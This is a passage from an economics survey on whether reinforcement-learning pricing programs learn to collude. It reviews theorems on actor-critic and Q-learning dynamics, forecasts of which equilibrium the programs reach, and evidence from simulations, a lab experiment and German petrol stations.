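*Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2024) obtains sharper results for actor-critic learners. In these programs, a critic estimates the value of each action in each state, and an actor holds the current policy. The actor moves the policy a small step towards the action with the highest estimated value, plus some random noise. Unlike a Q-table, this method can handle a continuous range of actions.

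If the critic's estimates become accurate quickly enough and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the policies follow the differential equation

$$\dot\rho = B(\rho) - \rho,$$

where ρ lists what every seller does in every state and $B(\rho)$ lists the best responses. Each policy moves towards the best response to the others. Possnig proves that the programs settle at a stable equilibrium of this equation with positive probability, and never at an unstable one. They may also end up in a cycle or something more complicated.

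The state is whatever summary of the past the designer lets the programs see. In Possnig's main example, two sellers choose how much to produce, and the market price depends on total output and chance. Producing little corresponds to pricing high. Possnig compares two summaries, each with only two states:

- Under the last-price rule, the programs see whether the last price was above or below a cutoff.
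- Under the switching rule, a price below the cutoff moves the programs from state A to state B or back again, and a price above it leaves the state unchanged.

Suppose both sellers produce the competitive quantity in both states, and then one begins to produce slightly less in A and slightly more in B. Its rival now earns more in A. Under the switching rule, the state changes when the price is low, so the rival has a reason to cut its output in A to stay there and to raise its output in B to leave. This widens the difference between the two states, and the first seller has the same reasons to widen it further. Under the last-price rule, the next state depends only on current output, so the rival has the same incentive in both states. It changes its output equally in both, and the difference doesn't grow.

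Possnig's condition for the competitive outcome to be unstable is

$$\left|\,b + \gamma\,\frac{P'_{AB} + P'_{BA}}{\omega}\cdot\frac{u_2}{u_{11}}\right| > 1.$$

Here $b$ is the slope of a seller's best response in the one-shot game, between −1 and 0. $P'_{AB}$ and $P'_{BA}$ measure how much a little extra output raises the chance of moving from A to B and from B to A. The term $u_2$ is the effect of the rival's output on a seller's profit, $u_{11}$ is the curvature of profit in the seller's own output, and $\omega = 1 + \gamma(P_{AB} + P_{BA} - 1)$. Under the last-price rule with a single cutoff, the two derivatives cancel and the condition reduces to $|b| > 1$, which is false in this market. Under the switching rule, the two derivatives add.

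As a numerical example, suppose price minus unit cost averages 1 minus total output. The competitive quantity is then 1/3 each, $b$ is −0.5 and $u_2/u_{11}$ is 1/6. With γ = 0.95 and a cutoff at the average price, the condition requires $P'$ to exceed about 4.7. If the random part of the price is normally distributed, its standard deviation must be below about 0.084, or a quarter of the average margin. Above that, the price is too noisy a signal of output, and the competitive outcome stays stable even under the switching rule.

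For a class of such markets and patient sellers, Possnig shows that the switching rule can make the competitive outcome unstable and also create a collusive equilibrium, with low output in A and overproduction as punishment in B. The programs can learn that equilibrium only if it is itself stable. Under the last-price rule, the only symmetric equilibrium in the same markets is to repeat the competitive quantity. Whether a given algorithm can learn to compete in a given market may therefore depend on which summary of past prices it uses. *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion* (Possnig, 2026) extends the analysis to sellers who set prices, where the outcome again depends jointly on what the programs observe and on market conditions.

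### From low prices to high prices in self-play

Neither body of theory covers how Q-learners move from competition to collusion. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that they can do so in self-play, where both players act on one shared table of estimates. The players remember one round, and the proof starts from a table in which the low price has the higher estimate in every situation.

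The route goes through an intermediate strategy, lose-shift, which prices high after both agents have priced low and prices low otherwise. This example uses the payoffs above, γ = 0.8, a learning rate of 0.1 and no exploration. After both agents have priced low, the starting estimates are 1.5 for the high price and 2.5 for the low price. After both have priced high, they are 3 for the high price and 3.5 for the low price.

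| Rounds | Both copies | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–35 | Price low | After both low, the estimate for the low price falls from 2.5 to below 1.5 |
| 36–41 | Alternate between high and low | After both high, the estimate for the low price falls from 3.5 to below 3 |
| 42 onwards | Price high | After both high, the estimate for the high price rises from 3 towards 4 |

The starting estimates have to be optimistic, but within limits. Pricing low forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, so if the estimate for the high price after both priced low had started below 0.5, the copies would never have tried it. They would have alternated forever if the estimate for the high price after both priced high had started below about 2.06, the value of the low price in that situation while the copies alternate. Bertrand and colleagues also require this estimate to start below 4, the value of permanent high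 prices, so that it cannot fall once the copies settle on the high price.

The final strategy is win-stay, lose-shift, but without exploration the copies never learn the part that punishes undercutting. They always act alike, so neither ever undercuts the other. Their estimates for situations where one has undercut the other therefore keep their starting values, which happen to favour the low price.

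A second theorem covers learning with exploration. If the exploration and learning rates are small enough, the copies reach either win-stay, lose-shift or lose-shift with high probability, in a number of rounds inversely proportional to the learning rate. Bertrand and colleagues count both as cooperative, although two lose-shift players price high only every other round, which gives a collusion index of 0.5 with the payoffs used here. In their simulations, with γ = 0.6 and 100 runs of 2,000 rounds for each setting, cooperation was likely at low exploration and learning rates but never occurred when the players took the worse-looking action 20% of the time.

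Designers can set the starting estimates of a Q-table directly, but not those of a neural network. Bertrand and colleagues therefore suggest first training the network against a rival that prices at random. Such a rival often sets the high price, so both prices earn more against it than they will once everyone prices low. In the example, random play would lead to estimates of 2.6 for the high price and 2.75 for the low one in every situation, far above 0.5. The researchers trained a small neural network this way for 500 iterations, then let it play against itself while exploration decreased. It reached win-stay, lose-shift after roughly 6,000 iterations.

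The shared table is the most restrictive condition. It makes both copies switch to the high price in the same round, while a program with its own table might switch first and learn that pricing high alone pays badly. Two sellers that license the same software would not normally share live estimates. Bertrand and colleagues point to earlier simulations in which separate learners still cooperated most of the time while moving between several strategies, but their proof does not cover separate learners.

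### Why "can be learned from nearby" is weaker than "will be learned"

At γ = 0.8, all-defect, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift are all strict equilibria in the example. The local theorem for Q-learners applies to each of them, so competition and collusion are both stable when the programs start near them. A seller who installs two untrained programs has no reason to expect them to start near either one.

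Possnig's "positive probability" has a similar weakness, because the theorem sets no minimum for it. It could be one in two or one in a billion. The probability is positive from any starting point because a large enough random shock can move the policies into the basin of any stable equilibrium. So if a market has both a stable competitive equilibrium and a stable collusive one, the programs can learn either.

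Continued exploration also keeps collusion from being permanent. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that when Q-learners with one round of memory keep exploring and learn slowly enough, they can move from any pair of strategies to any pair made up of best responses. They can therefore enter collusion and leave it again, and even programs that start at a collusive equilibrium will eventually leave it.

The results show more clearly what the programs cannot learn than what they will learn. In the example, a discount factor below 0.22 rules out threats as the source of permanently high prices, but not the spontaneous coupling seen in programs without memory. If an equilibrium is unstable under Possnig's equation, actor-critic learners of that type will not settle there. For the remaining equilibria, the forecast depends on the sizes of the basins of attraction, which Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave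 to later work.

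## Predicting which stable outcome the agents reach

In the previous section's example (T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1 and S = 0), all-defect, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift are all stable if the programs are patient. We can choose among them by asking how programs divide their time if they never stop exploring, which outcome they reach from a random start, or which outcome dominates as exploration becomes very rare.

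### Comparing stability under constant exploration

Programs that explore at a constant rate keep moving between strategies, so Meylahn and Schäfer predict how the programs divide their time. In each of the four situations a program can remember, one price has a higher estimated value than the other. The program changes strategy only if a run of unusual rewards reverses that order in some situation, which is most likely where the gap between the two estimates is smallest. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore compare the smallest gap under win-stay, lose-shift with the smallest gap under all-defect, and predict that the strategy whose smallest gap is larger will last longer.

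With ε = 0.1, a program makes the move it doesn't prefer 5% of the time. Under the payoffs above, the low price therefore earns 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145 per round against an all-defect rival, and the high price earns 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The rival's later moves don't depend on what the program does now, so the low price is better by 0.105 in every situation.

Under win-stay, lose-shift, the gap is smallest after both sellers have priced high or both have priced low, when the strategy calls for a high price. Undercutting earns 0.955 in that round instead of 0.76, a gain of 0.195. But it also raises the probability that the next round is a punishment round by 90 percentage points, and a punishment round earns 0.145 instead of 0.76. The gap in favour of the high price is therefore 0.9 × 0.615γ − 0.195, where γ is the discount factor. This reaches 0.105 at γ = 0.54. In general, the critical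 discount factor is

$$\gamma^c = \frac{2(T+P-R-S)}{(1-\varepsilon)\left[2(R-P)-\varepsilon(R+T-P-S)\right]}.$$

At γ = 0.8, the smallest gap under win-stay, lose-shift is about 0.25, more than twice the gap under all-defect, so mutual undercutting should not dominate. The condition for this is stricter than the one for an equilibrium. At this exploration rate, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium from γ = 0.35 upwards, but between 0.35 and 0.54 the programs should still spend most of their time undercutting each other.

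If joint high prices yield a payoff of only 0.6 instead of 0.8, the formula gives a threshold discount factor of 1.31. A discount factor can't exceed 1, so the forecast is never cooperation, however patient the agents are. With the other payoffs unchanged, a forecast of cooperation is possible only if joint high prices yield more than about 0.66.

To test the formula, Meylahn and Schäfer simulated 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates. They ran each combination for 200 million periods from ten sets of starting estimates, including those that belong to each of the three equilibria. They counted an outcome as cooperative if the programs spent more time in cooperative strategy pairs than in uncooperative ones.

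They scored the forecasts with the macro F1 score, which reflects both how often a forecast of each type is wrong and how many cases of each type the forecasts miss. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that always predicts undercutting scores at most 0.5. The formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95. Moving the boundary in either direction lowered the score, which suggests that the formula puts it in about the right place.

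It does less well in three respects:

- **High discount factors.** Accuracy fell as the discount factor rose, and the test stopped at 0.85. The benchmark experiment of Calvano and colleagues uses 0.95.
- **Slow learning and little exploration.** The main test used learning and exploration rates between 0.1 and 0.2. When both were 0.025, the score fell to 0.82, and the formula missed more than a third of the cases of one type.
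- **Joint high prices.** The score was about 0.95 for predicting whether both sellers price low most of the time, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for predicting whether both price high most of the time. Near the boundary, the programs spend much of their time with one price high and the other low, taking turns in the two roles about equally.

The formula therefore forecasts when mutual undercutting stops dominating, but is less informative about how high prices will be. It also assumes that the programs' starting point eventually stops affecting their behavior. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture this, and their simulations support it in the range of the main test, but they have not proved it. Their theorem that programs keep returning to certain strategies requires a learning rate below one in a million in the example with γ = 0.8.

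### Computing basins when programs change gradually

Some programs keep their strategy fixed for a long batch of rounds and then revise it. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) analyse a version in which each program uses the batch to learn what each price is worth against the rival's current strategy, then moves the values it acts on partway towards what it has learned. If the batches are long enough, the programs reach an equilibrium with high probability in a large class of games that includes this one.

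To make the calculation manageable, Martucci and colleagues let each program base its price only on whether both sellers priced high in the last round. That leaves four strategies, and over a range of discount factors both all-defect and grim trigger are stable.

If programs switch to the best response immediately, counting the possible starting pairs gives the size of each basin. In this range, the best response to grim trigger is grim trigger, and the best response to any other strategy is all-defect. When two programs start with random strategies, the probability that both start with grim trigger is 1/16, and they then keep it. The probability that exactly one does is 6/16, and each equilibrium is then equally likely because the result depends on which program revises its strategy first. Grim trigger's basin is therefore 1/16 + 3/16, or one quarter. *Can Decentralized Q-learning learn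 to collude?* (2024) summarises earlier work that quantified the likelihood of collusion for a learning algorithm with a proof of convergence.

Gradual updating leaves the equilibria unchanged but affects which program switches strategy first. If one program plays all-defect and the other plays grim trigger, their estimates of the best price after a round of joint high prices move in opposite directions. The all-defect program's estimates move towards favouring the high price, and the grim-trigger program's towards favouring the low price. The program whose preference reverses first adopts its rival's strategy, and then neither has a reason to change. A program is likely to reverse sooner if its estimates are moving towards a larger gap between the values of the two prices, because each update then moves them further.

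The table shows this for two sets of payoffs that Martucci and colleagues simulated, with T = 1, S = 0, a discount factor of 0.75 and ε = 0.1. The last row comes from their formula for very small updates.

| | R = 0.7, P = 0.2 | R = 0.8, P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap the undercutter moves towards, in favour of the high price | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Gap the grim-trigger program moves towards, in favour of the low price | 0.21 | 0.49 |
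| Chance that both end up with grim trigger if they switch at once | 50% | 50% |
| Chance if they change gradually | 85% | 39% |

For example, suppose R = 0.7 and P = 0.2, each program's value for its own price starts 1 above its value for the alternative, and each update moves the values 1% of the way to their targets. The undercutter's ordering reverses after about 90 updates, before the grim-trigger program's would have at about 175, so both end up with grim trigger.

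Gradual updating thus enlarges whichever basin the value gaps already favour. Greater patience and less exploration can change which basin they favour. In the game with R = 0.8 and P = 0.5, raising the discount factor to 0.95 and lowering ε to 0.05 increases the chance that the agents reach grim trigger from 39% to 90%.

The figures of 85% and 39% apply when the starting gaps are evenly distributed. If a program instead draws the values themselves evenly from a range, small gaps are more common than large ones, and the figures become about 82% and 42%. A forecaster should therefore use the distribution that the program draws from.

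Martucci and colleagues prove that grim trigger's basin covers between 1/16 and 3/4 of all starting strategies for any size of update, and they derive narrower bounds for very small updates. In 2,000 simulated runs for each combination of settings, the results stayed within the narrower bounds when updates were smallest, and the formula in the table still predicted the results well for updates of up to about half the distance. In one setting, gradual updating enlarged the basin from 25% to roughly 60%. These simulations calculated the values exactly instead of estimating them from a batch, so they don't test the effect of sampling noise.

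A large basin of attraction for grim trigger also doesn't imply high prices, because two grim-trigger programs that keep exploring rarely both price high. Martucci and colleagues call the grim-trigger equilibrium cooperative, whereas Meylahn and Schäfer classify the same strategy as uncooperative. The forecast is more useful for predicting prices if the programs stop exploring after a run of joint high prices.

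### How sampling noise favours cooperation

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from exploratory price cuts, so its basin matters more for prices. Computing this basin requires all four remembered situations. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) estimated the basin for payoffs of 1 for joint cooperation and 0 for joint defection, with two pairs of values for T and S.

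The researchers first removed all noise from learning, as if each program could average over infinitely many rounds before every update. When the programs switched immediately to the best response, at most 1 in 64 starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift. With gradual updates and a discount factor of 0.99, up to 40–50% did, provided the learning and exploration rates were below about 0.1.

They then restored the noise by having the programs learn from batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds. The share of runs in win-stay, lose-shift rose to over 80%, about twice the level without noise. The shares in all-defect and grim trigger rose at first and then fell. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random errors in the estimates make programs leave those two strategies more easily than win-stay, lose-shift. A basin calculated without noise can therefore substantially underestimate collusion, and so can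 a simulation that ends too early.

This explanation fits the comparison of value gaps. For the two sets of payoffs that Barfuss and Meylahn used, Meylahn and Schäfer's formula gives critical discount factors of about 0.90 and 0.63 at ε = 0.1. Both are below the discount factor of 0.99, so the formula also predicts that mutual defection won't dominate. The agreement is only suggestive, because the learning rules differ slightly and 0.99 is well above the discount factors in Meylahn and Schäfer's test.

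Barfuss and Meylahn varied the learning rate, the exploration rate and the batch size (from 1,000 to 10,000 rounds), and found that the share of win-stay, lose-shift was close to 100% for many combinations. They also point out a trade-off between how likely cooperation is and how long it takes to develop. Batch learning needed on the order of 100,000 rounds, compared with about a million for programs that updated after every round.

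### Finding the stochastically stable outcome

As exploration becomes very rare, programs spend almost all their time in the outcomes that are hardest to leave. Finding these outcomes normally requires comparing the difficulty of every route between outcomes. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, design a learner for which this difficulty depends only on the outcome the programs are leaving.

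Each program has a belief, which is an estimate of how often its rivals take each action in each situation. Learning proceeds in long epochs:

1. During an epoch, the program plays an approximately best response to its belief and keeps its strategy fixed.
2. At the end, it may test whether its belief fits what it observed.
3. If the belief fails the test, the program draws a new one at random.
4. If the belief passes, the program usually keeps it, but still draws a new one with probability $\xi^{f(V)}$. Here ξ is a small number, V is the total discounted profit that the program expects, and f is an increasing function that the designer chooses. The more profit a program expects, the less it explores.

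When every belief is accurate, play is close to an equilibrium and stays there until a program explores. A single new belief can change that program's behaviour enough to make every program's belief wrong. All of them may then fail their tests and draw new beliefs, which can lead to any other outcome without another rare event. How long an outcome lasts therefore depends on the program most likely to explore, which is the one with the lowest f(V).

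For example, take ξ = 0.01 and two programs that test after every epoch:

| Outcome | f(V) for programs 1 and 2 | Chance per epoch that each explores | Average wait until one explores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1 and 1 | 1 in 100 for both | About 50 epochs |
| Unequal collusion | 5 and 2 | 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 10,000 | About 10,000 epochs |
| Equal collusion | 2.5 and 2.5 | 1 in 100,000 for both | About 50,000 epochs |

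Unequal collusion has the highest total, but program 2 does poorly and soon explores. Equal collusion lasts longest. As ξ shrinks, the differences in waiting time grow without limit, so the programs spend almost all epochs in equal collusion. Wang and Wu prove that, in general, the stochastically stable outcomes are approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest f(V) among the programs.

The designer's choice of f thus affects who benefits. If one firm's program explores as though its profits were half as large, the selection rule favours outcomes that give that firm more. A firm could therefore gain by using software that explores more at a given level of profit.

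Longer memory cannot worsen the best result that the worst-off program can get in equilibrium. A program that remembers three rounds can ignore the oldest and play any strategy available to a program that remembers two, so every equilibrium available with shorter memory remains available. The best result may improve, because longer memory allows longer punishments.

Wang and Wu apply the theorem to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and a larger total output lowers the price. They assume that some combination of outputs gives every firm more than the competitive profit. If firms are patient enough, remember enough rounds and observe each other's output accurately enough, some choice of learning parameters makes every stochastically stable outcome collusive. If the firms are also identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest they can earn when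 all produce the same amount.

A short memory can be enough. In the proof, punishment has to last long enough for the lost profit to exceed the gain from cheating once. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. Two firms earn 0.111 each per round under competition and 0.125 each if they split the monopoly output. A firm that cheats optimally earns 0.141 for one round. Cheating therefore gains a firm about 0.016, and each round of punishment loses it 0.014, so two rounds of punishment are enough for very patient firms with nearly perfect information.

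This result doesn't carry over directly to Q-learning. An epsilon-greedy Q-learner explores equally often whether its profits are high or low, while Wang and Wu's belief-testing learner explores less when it expects to do well. A Q-learner also changes one estimate at a time, whereas a new belief can change the belief-testing learner's whole strategy at once. A Q-learner needs only its own profits, while the belief-testing learner has to know how profits depend on everyone's actions. For memoryless epsilon-greedy learners, Xu and Zhao found that competition was the only stochastically stable outcome in the games they studied.

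So the theorem is best read as evidence about design. A rule that makes agents explore less when profits are good can favour collusion, even though it seems harmless and doesn't refer to rivals' profits. Wang and Wu report no simulations, and they acknowledge that their learner needs coordinated epochs and restarts and that the number of situations grows quickly as the learner remembers more.

### When the long run is longer than the product's life

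A correct forecast of long-run behaviour can fail to describe what buyers experience if the programs are replaced too soon. Suppose two programs compete for an average of 10 million rounds before switching to collusion, then collude for an average of 90 million before switching back. In the long run, they collude 90% of the time. But if they start out competing and their owners replace them after a million rounds, there is only about a 10% chance that they ever collude, and on average they collude in less than 5% of those rounds.

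The rounds in these studies correspond to very different lengths of time, depending on how often a seller changes prices:

| Number of rounds | One price every five minutes | One price every second |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (batch learning in Barfuss and Meylahn) | About 1 year | About 1 day |
| 1 million (their program that updates every round) | About 9.5 years | About 12 days |
| 200 million (length of Meylahn and Schäfer's runs) | About 1,900 years | About 6 years |

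Meylahn and Schäfer ran their simulations for 200 million periods so that the starting point would no longer matter, though many settings may need far fewer. But with low learning and exploration rates, the share of time that programs spent in each strategy still depended on the starting estimates at the end, especially at high discount factors. A seller might choose these settings, since exploration costs money.

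The chance that Wang and Wu's learner explores indicates how long an outcome lasts, but not how long the programs take to find it. Suppose each program considers 11 possible beliefs about what its rival does in each of four situations. That gives 14,641 complete beliefs per program and about 214 million pairs. If each program draws its complete belief uniformly at random, the two need that many joint draws on average to reach a particular pair, and each draw takes an epoch of many rounds. Several pairs may lead to similar prices, which shortens the search, but a finer set of possible beliefs or a longer memory makes it far longer.

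The earlier check on run length, which starts some runs from high prices and others from low ones, also shows whether a long-run forecast is relevant, provided each run lasts only as long as the seller expects to use the programs. If the two groups still differ at the end, the starting estimates matter more, and the forecaster should use basins of attraction or simulate from the programs' actual starting estimates.

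### Comparing the methods

With the payoffs from the beginning of this section and ε = 0.1, the methods can give different predictions for the same market. At a discount factor of 0.4, Meylahn and Schäfer's formula predicts mostly low prices, because 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.54. If one program starts with all-defect and the other with grim trigger, Martucci and colleagues' formula gives a 71% chance that both end up with grim trigger, though prices would still be low if exploration continued. Wang and Wu's learner would tend towards high prices with suitable parameters, since an equilibrium exists in which both sellers earn about 0.8.

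At a discount factor of 0.8, the agents have a 97% chance of reaching grim trigger from the same start, and Meylahn and Schäfer's formula no longer predicts that mutual undercutting dominates. The learning rule matters most when the agents are just patient enough for collusion to be possible.

| Method | What the forecaster needs | What it predicts | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
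| Smallest value gaps (Meylahn and Schäfer) | Payoffs, discount factor, exploration rate | Whether mutual undercutting takes up most of the long run | Two prices, one round of memory, learning and exploration rates of 0.1 to 0.2, discount factors of 0.55 to 0.85 |
| Basins under gradual updating (Martucci and colleagues) | The same, plus the size of updates and the distribution of starting values | The chance of reaching grim trigger or all-defect | Two prices, two remembered situations, discount factors of 0.5 to 0.95, no sampling noise |
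| Simulation with sampling noise (Barfuss and Meylahn) | The full learning rule, including batch size | The share of runs in each strategy after a given time | Two prices, two sets of payoffs, discount factors close to 1 |
| Stochastic stability (Wang and Wu) | Payoffs, discount factor, recall, what sellers observe, and how exploration depends on profit | The outcomes that dominate when exploration is very rare | Proof only, for any finite number of actions and players |

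## Judging whether a forecast from simulation holds in a market

The tests in the previous section compared forecasts with simulated programs, which had as many rounds as they needed and kept facing the rival they had trained with. Few sellers are in that position, and sellers also choose their own software and can overrule it.

### Training time

In *Artificial Collusion*, Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel argue that Q-learning with fading exploration can collude only late, if at all. They reduce Calvano and colleagues' market to two prices, the competitive price and the monopoly price. While a rival sets most of its prices at random, its next price hardly depends on what the program does, so the program can't learn to expect punishment. The strategy win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only when the exploration rate has fallen below 0.29. When exploration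 fades at rate β = 0.0001, that takes 12,308 rounds, and in 1,000 simulated runs hardly any pair played win-stay, lose-shift before then. At the slower fading of the benchmark experiment, it would take about 308,000 rounds.

Even then, both programs must first try the high price in the same round. As exploration fades, the chance of that falls from about 2% at round 12,308 to less than 0.01% by round 40,000. In the end, 41% of pairs played win-stay, lose-shift, and about 53% had strategies that were not an equilibrium. When den Boer and his co-authors made exploration fade ten times faster, the share of runs that ended in win-stay, lose-shift or grim trigger fell from 46% to 16%.

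They also ask whether a firm would care about profits that come so late. At a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 rounds add less than 0.1% to a firm's discounted profit, and the programs price at random in more than 164 of those first 165 rounds. Any extra profit in that period arises because most prices on the list are above the competitive price. With a list centred on the competitive price, random pricing earns about a quarter less than competitive pricing.

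Slow learning is a stronger argument than discounting, since a million hourly price changes take 114 years. The discounting argument is weaker because a firm can train a program with one discount factor and value its own profits with another. In den Boer and colleagues' own example, a discount factor of 0.9999 fits daily price changes and an interest rate of 3.7% a year. Profits would then matter for about 230 years.

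### Faster learners

A Q-table treats 1.50 and 1.54 as unrelated prices, so the program has to learn about each separately. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested soft actor-critic, in which one neural network estimates the value of any price and another chooses prices. The value estimates use function approximation, so each observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices. The program can explore less where it has found a clearly better price, and it maximises average profit, so training needs no discount factor.

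Frick put two of these programs in Calvano and colleagues' market for 50,000 rounds and repeated the experiment 100 times. The programs' only inputs were market prices and their own profits. Profits first fell towards the competitive level and then climbed, and the final collusion index averaged about 0.3, ranging from 0.1 to 0.6. Frick then forced each program in turn to undercut its rival for one round. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of these tests. In those cases the rival lowered its price too, before prices gradually recovered.

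Neither number is strong evidence of collusion by itself. Random pricing over the same range gives an index of about 0.4, higher than the trained programs' average. The share of unprofitable cuts was already 41% after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive and programs had little to gain from undercutting. It fell to 29% by round 30,000 before rising again. The better evidence comes from the minority of runs in which the programs both kept prices high and punished cuts.

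Whether 50,000 rounds is commercially realistic depends on how often prices change. That many rounds would take almost six years if prices changed hourly and about six months if they changed every five minutes. A round also has to last long enough for customers to respond to the new price, which rules out very short rounds in many markets.

Frick also tried another neural-network method, proximal policy optimisation, which reached an index above 0.8 in about 5,000 rounds, or seven months if prices change hourly. It colluded naively, charging high prices whatever the rival did. Buyers would pay close to the monopoly price until a rival exploited such a program.

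A forecaster therefore shouldn't predict competition just because Q-learning is slow. The equations for Q-tables don't describe these networks, and Frick points out that Possnig's convergence proofs don't cover them either. Forecasts about such programs have to rely mostly on simulation.

### Unfamiliar rivals

Firms could avoid the cost of exploring in the market by training their programs offline in a simulation, but they would then have to guess demand and which rival the program will meet. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested how much the rival matters. They trained pairs of Q-learners until the programs settled, in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues, with 20 prices and various levels of cost. The average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on cost.

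They then took one program from each of two training runs that differed only in their random numbers, switched off learning and let the two compete. On average, collusion disappeared and profits were competitive, however long the programs played. When the new rival's cost also differed from the training rival's, the index was on average 72% lower than in training.

The programs had overfitted, learning responses that worked only with their training partner. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but punish price cuts differently. When one program from each pair met, neither had learned the other's route back to high prices. This agrees with the later test by Eschenbaum and Meylahn, in which the index fell to 0.14 after a similar swap of partners.

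A model with only two prices understates the effect of exchanging partners, because any two programs that have learned win-stay, lose-shift are compatible. Even in den Boer and his co-authors' two-price simulation, the effect would be noticeable. There, 43% of individual programs ended with win-stay, lose-shift. If we paired programs from different runs at random, both would play it in only about 18% of pairs, compared with 41% of pairs that trained together.

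When Eschenbaum and colleagues let the programs keep updating their estimates against the new rival, collusion returned, with the index recovering to a fairly high level even without exploration, but this again took very many rounds. If each program saw only its own last price, the index against a new rival was almost the same as in training, and it was high in markets with higher costs. But such a program cannot respond to a rival's price cut, so punishment can't be protecting its high price, and a rival that keeps learning might undercut it.

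It therefore matters whether competitors run the same trained program or only the same type of program. A shared supplier could remove the mismatch by selling them all the same finished strategy. Differences between the sellers themselves can also make collusion harder. In the pricing model of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), for example, a less patient seller has more reason to undercut.

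### Which algorithm a seller would choose

In most simulations, both sellers use the same learning rule. Den Boer and his co-authors let one seller switch to Exp3, a standard algorithm that keeps a running score for each price and chooses high-scoring prices more often. Whatever the rival does, the seller using Exp3 is guaranteed a profit within a known amount of what the best single fixed price would have earned. The table shows each seller's collusion index, calculated from profits with a discount factor of 0.9999.

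| Own algorithm | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

The choice of algorithm is itself a prisoner's dilemma. A seller earns more with Exp3 whichever algorithm its rival uses, but both sellers earn less when both use Exp3 than when both use Q-learning.

The experiment shows that a Q-learner is easy to exploit while it is still learning, but it provides less evidence about one that has finished. The profits come almost entirely from the first 84,516 rounds, and the Q-learner still makes about 71% of its moves at random at the end of that period. The positive numbers also reflect the price list, as they did for random pricing.

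Den Boer and colleagues think collusion by algorithms is possible. They expect a practical colluding program to need one part that searches for a collusive price, one that competes, and one that determines which of the two suits the current rival. They cite two earlier papers that built such programs. In the published version of *Artificial Collusion*, they conclude that using the same Q-learning algorithm with the same settings from the same moment suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

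*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of settings as a game. Two designers each choose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learner. Each setting has ten possible values, which gives 1,000 designs per seller and a million pairs. The researchers simulated every pair 40 times in a market with identical goods and seven prices. A designer's payoff was the average profit over all 40,000 rounds, including the rounds spent learning.

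The game has a single equilibrium, in which both designers choose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. Prices then fluctuate and average only slightly above the competitive level. Whenever no change to the pair of designs could benefit both sellers, the two designs differ. One program learns fast, explores a lot and gives future profits a large weight, while the other learns slowly, explores little and gives them a small weight. The second program earns more. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that highly collusive prices require designers to coordinate their settings, which they regard as explicit collusion.

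That conclusion is stronger than the simulations support. Every design in the main game explores at a constant rate, so the game does not directly test the fading exploration that Calvano and colleagues used. Its 40,000 rounds are also only about a tenth of the time their fastest programs needed. Sellers might also end up with matching settings without any agreement, for instance by keeping a supplier's defaults or following industry practice. But the equilibrium is consistent with Conjeaud's proof that sellers who choose their own exploration rates still earn somewhat more than the competitive profit. When rivals choose their software independently, a forecast of prices moderately above the competitive level is easier to defend than one of near-monopoly prices.

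### Managers who can refuse or overrule the software

A program also has no effect on prices if nobody uses it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which 300 people played in pairs as competing sellers. Each seller chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and the cheaper one sold to all 60 simulated buyers, who would pay up to 4. Prices of 0, 1 and 2 were competitive equilibria. Everyone played five repeated games with changing partners, and each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round.

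Participants were offered a trained Q-learner that played win-stay, lose-shift, with a high price of 4 and a low price of 1. They saw how well it had performed in an earlier experiment. One third of them had no access to it, another third could let it set all their prices for a whole game, and the rest could get its recommendations and override them.

Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the software, depending on the game and on whether they could override it. More people adopted it when they could, but adoption fell over time in both groups. The average market price, meaning the lower of the two sellers' prices, changed as follows:

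| Group | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Recommendations | 2.09 | 2.22 |

When both sellers delegated fully, the price was always 4. After the first game, though, both did so in only about a quarter of the pairs in that group. In about half, one person played against the software, and prices were lower. In the recommendations group, both sellers usually adopted the software but often undercut its suggested price. They tended to follow its advice to punish, but not its later advice to return to the high price.

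The experiment's stakes were small, and pricing managers with years of data might behave differently. The experiment also made collusion easier than it might be in a market, since everyone who adopted the software got the same trained program. Still, people without software reached 3.12, well above the competitive range, so a forecast of the harm from pricing software should compare its prices with what managers would otherwise charge. Comparing them with the competitive equilibrium, the usual benchmark, can make the software look responsible for high prices that people would have set anyway.

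### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Stephanie Assad and co-authors, who studied margins at German petrol stations before and after the stations adopted pricing software. In local markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted it, as Bichler and colleagues report, while prices at stations without a local competitor did not change. Margins did not rise when only one of the two stations adopted the software, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026).

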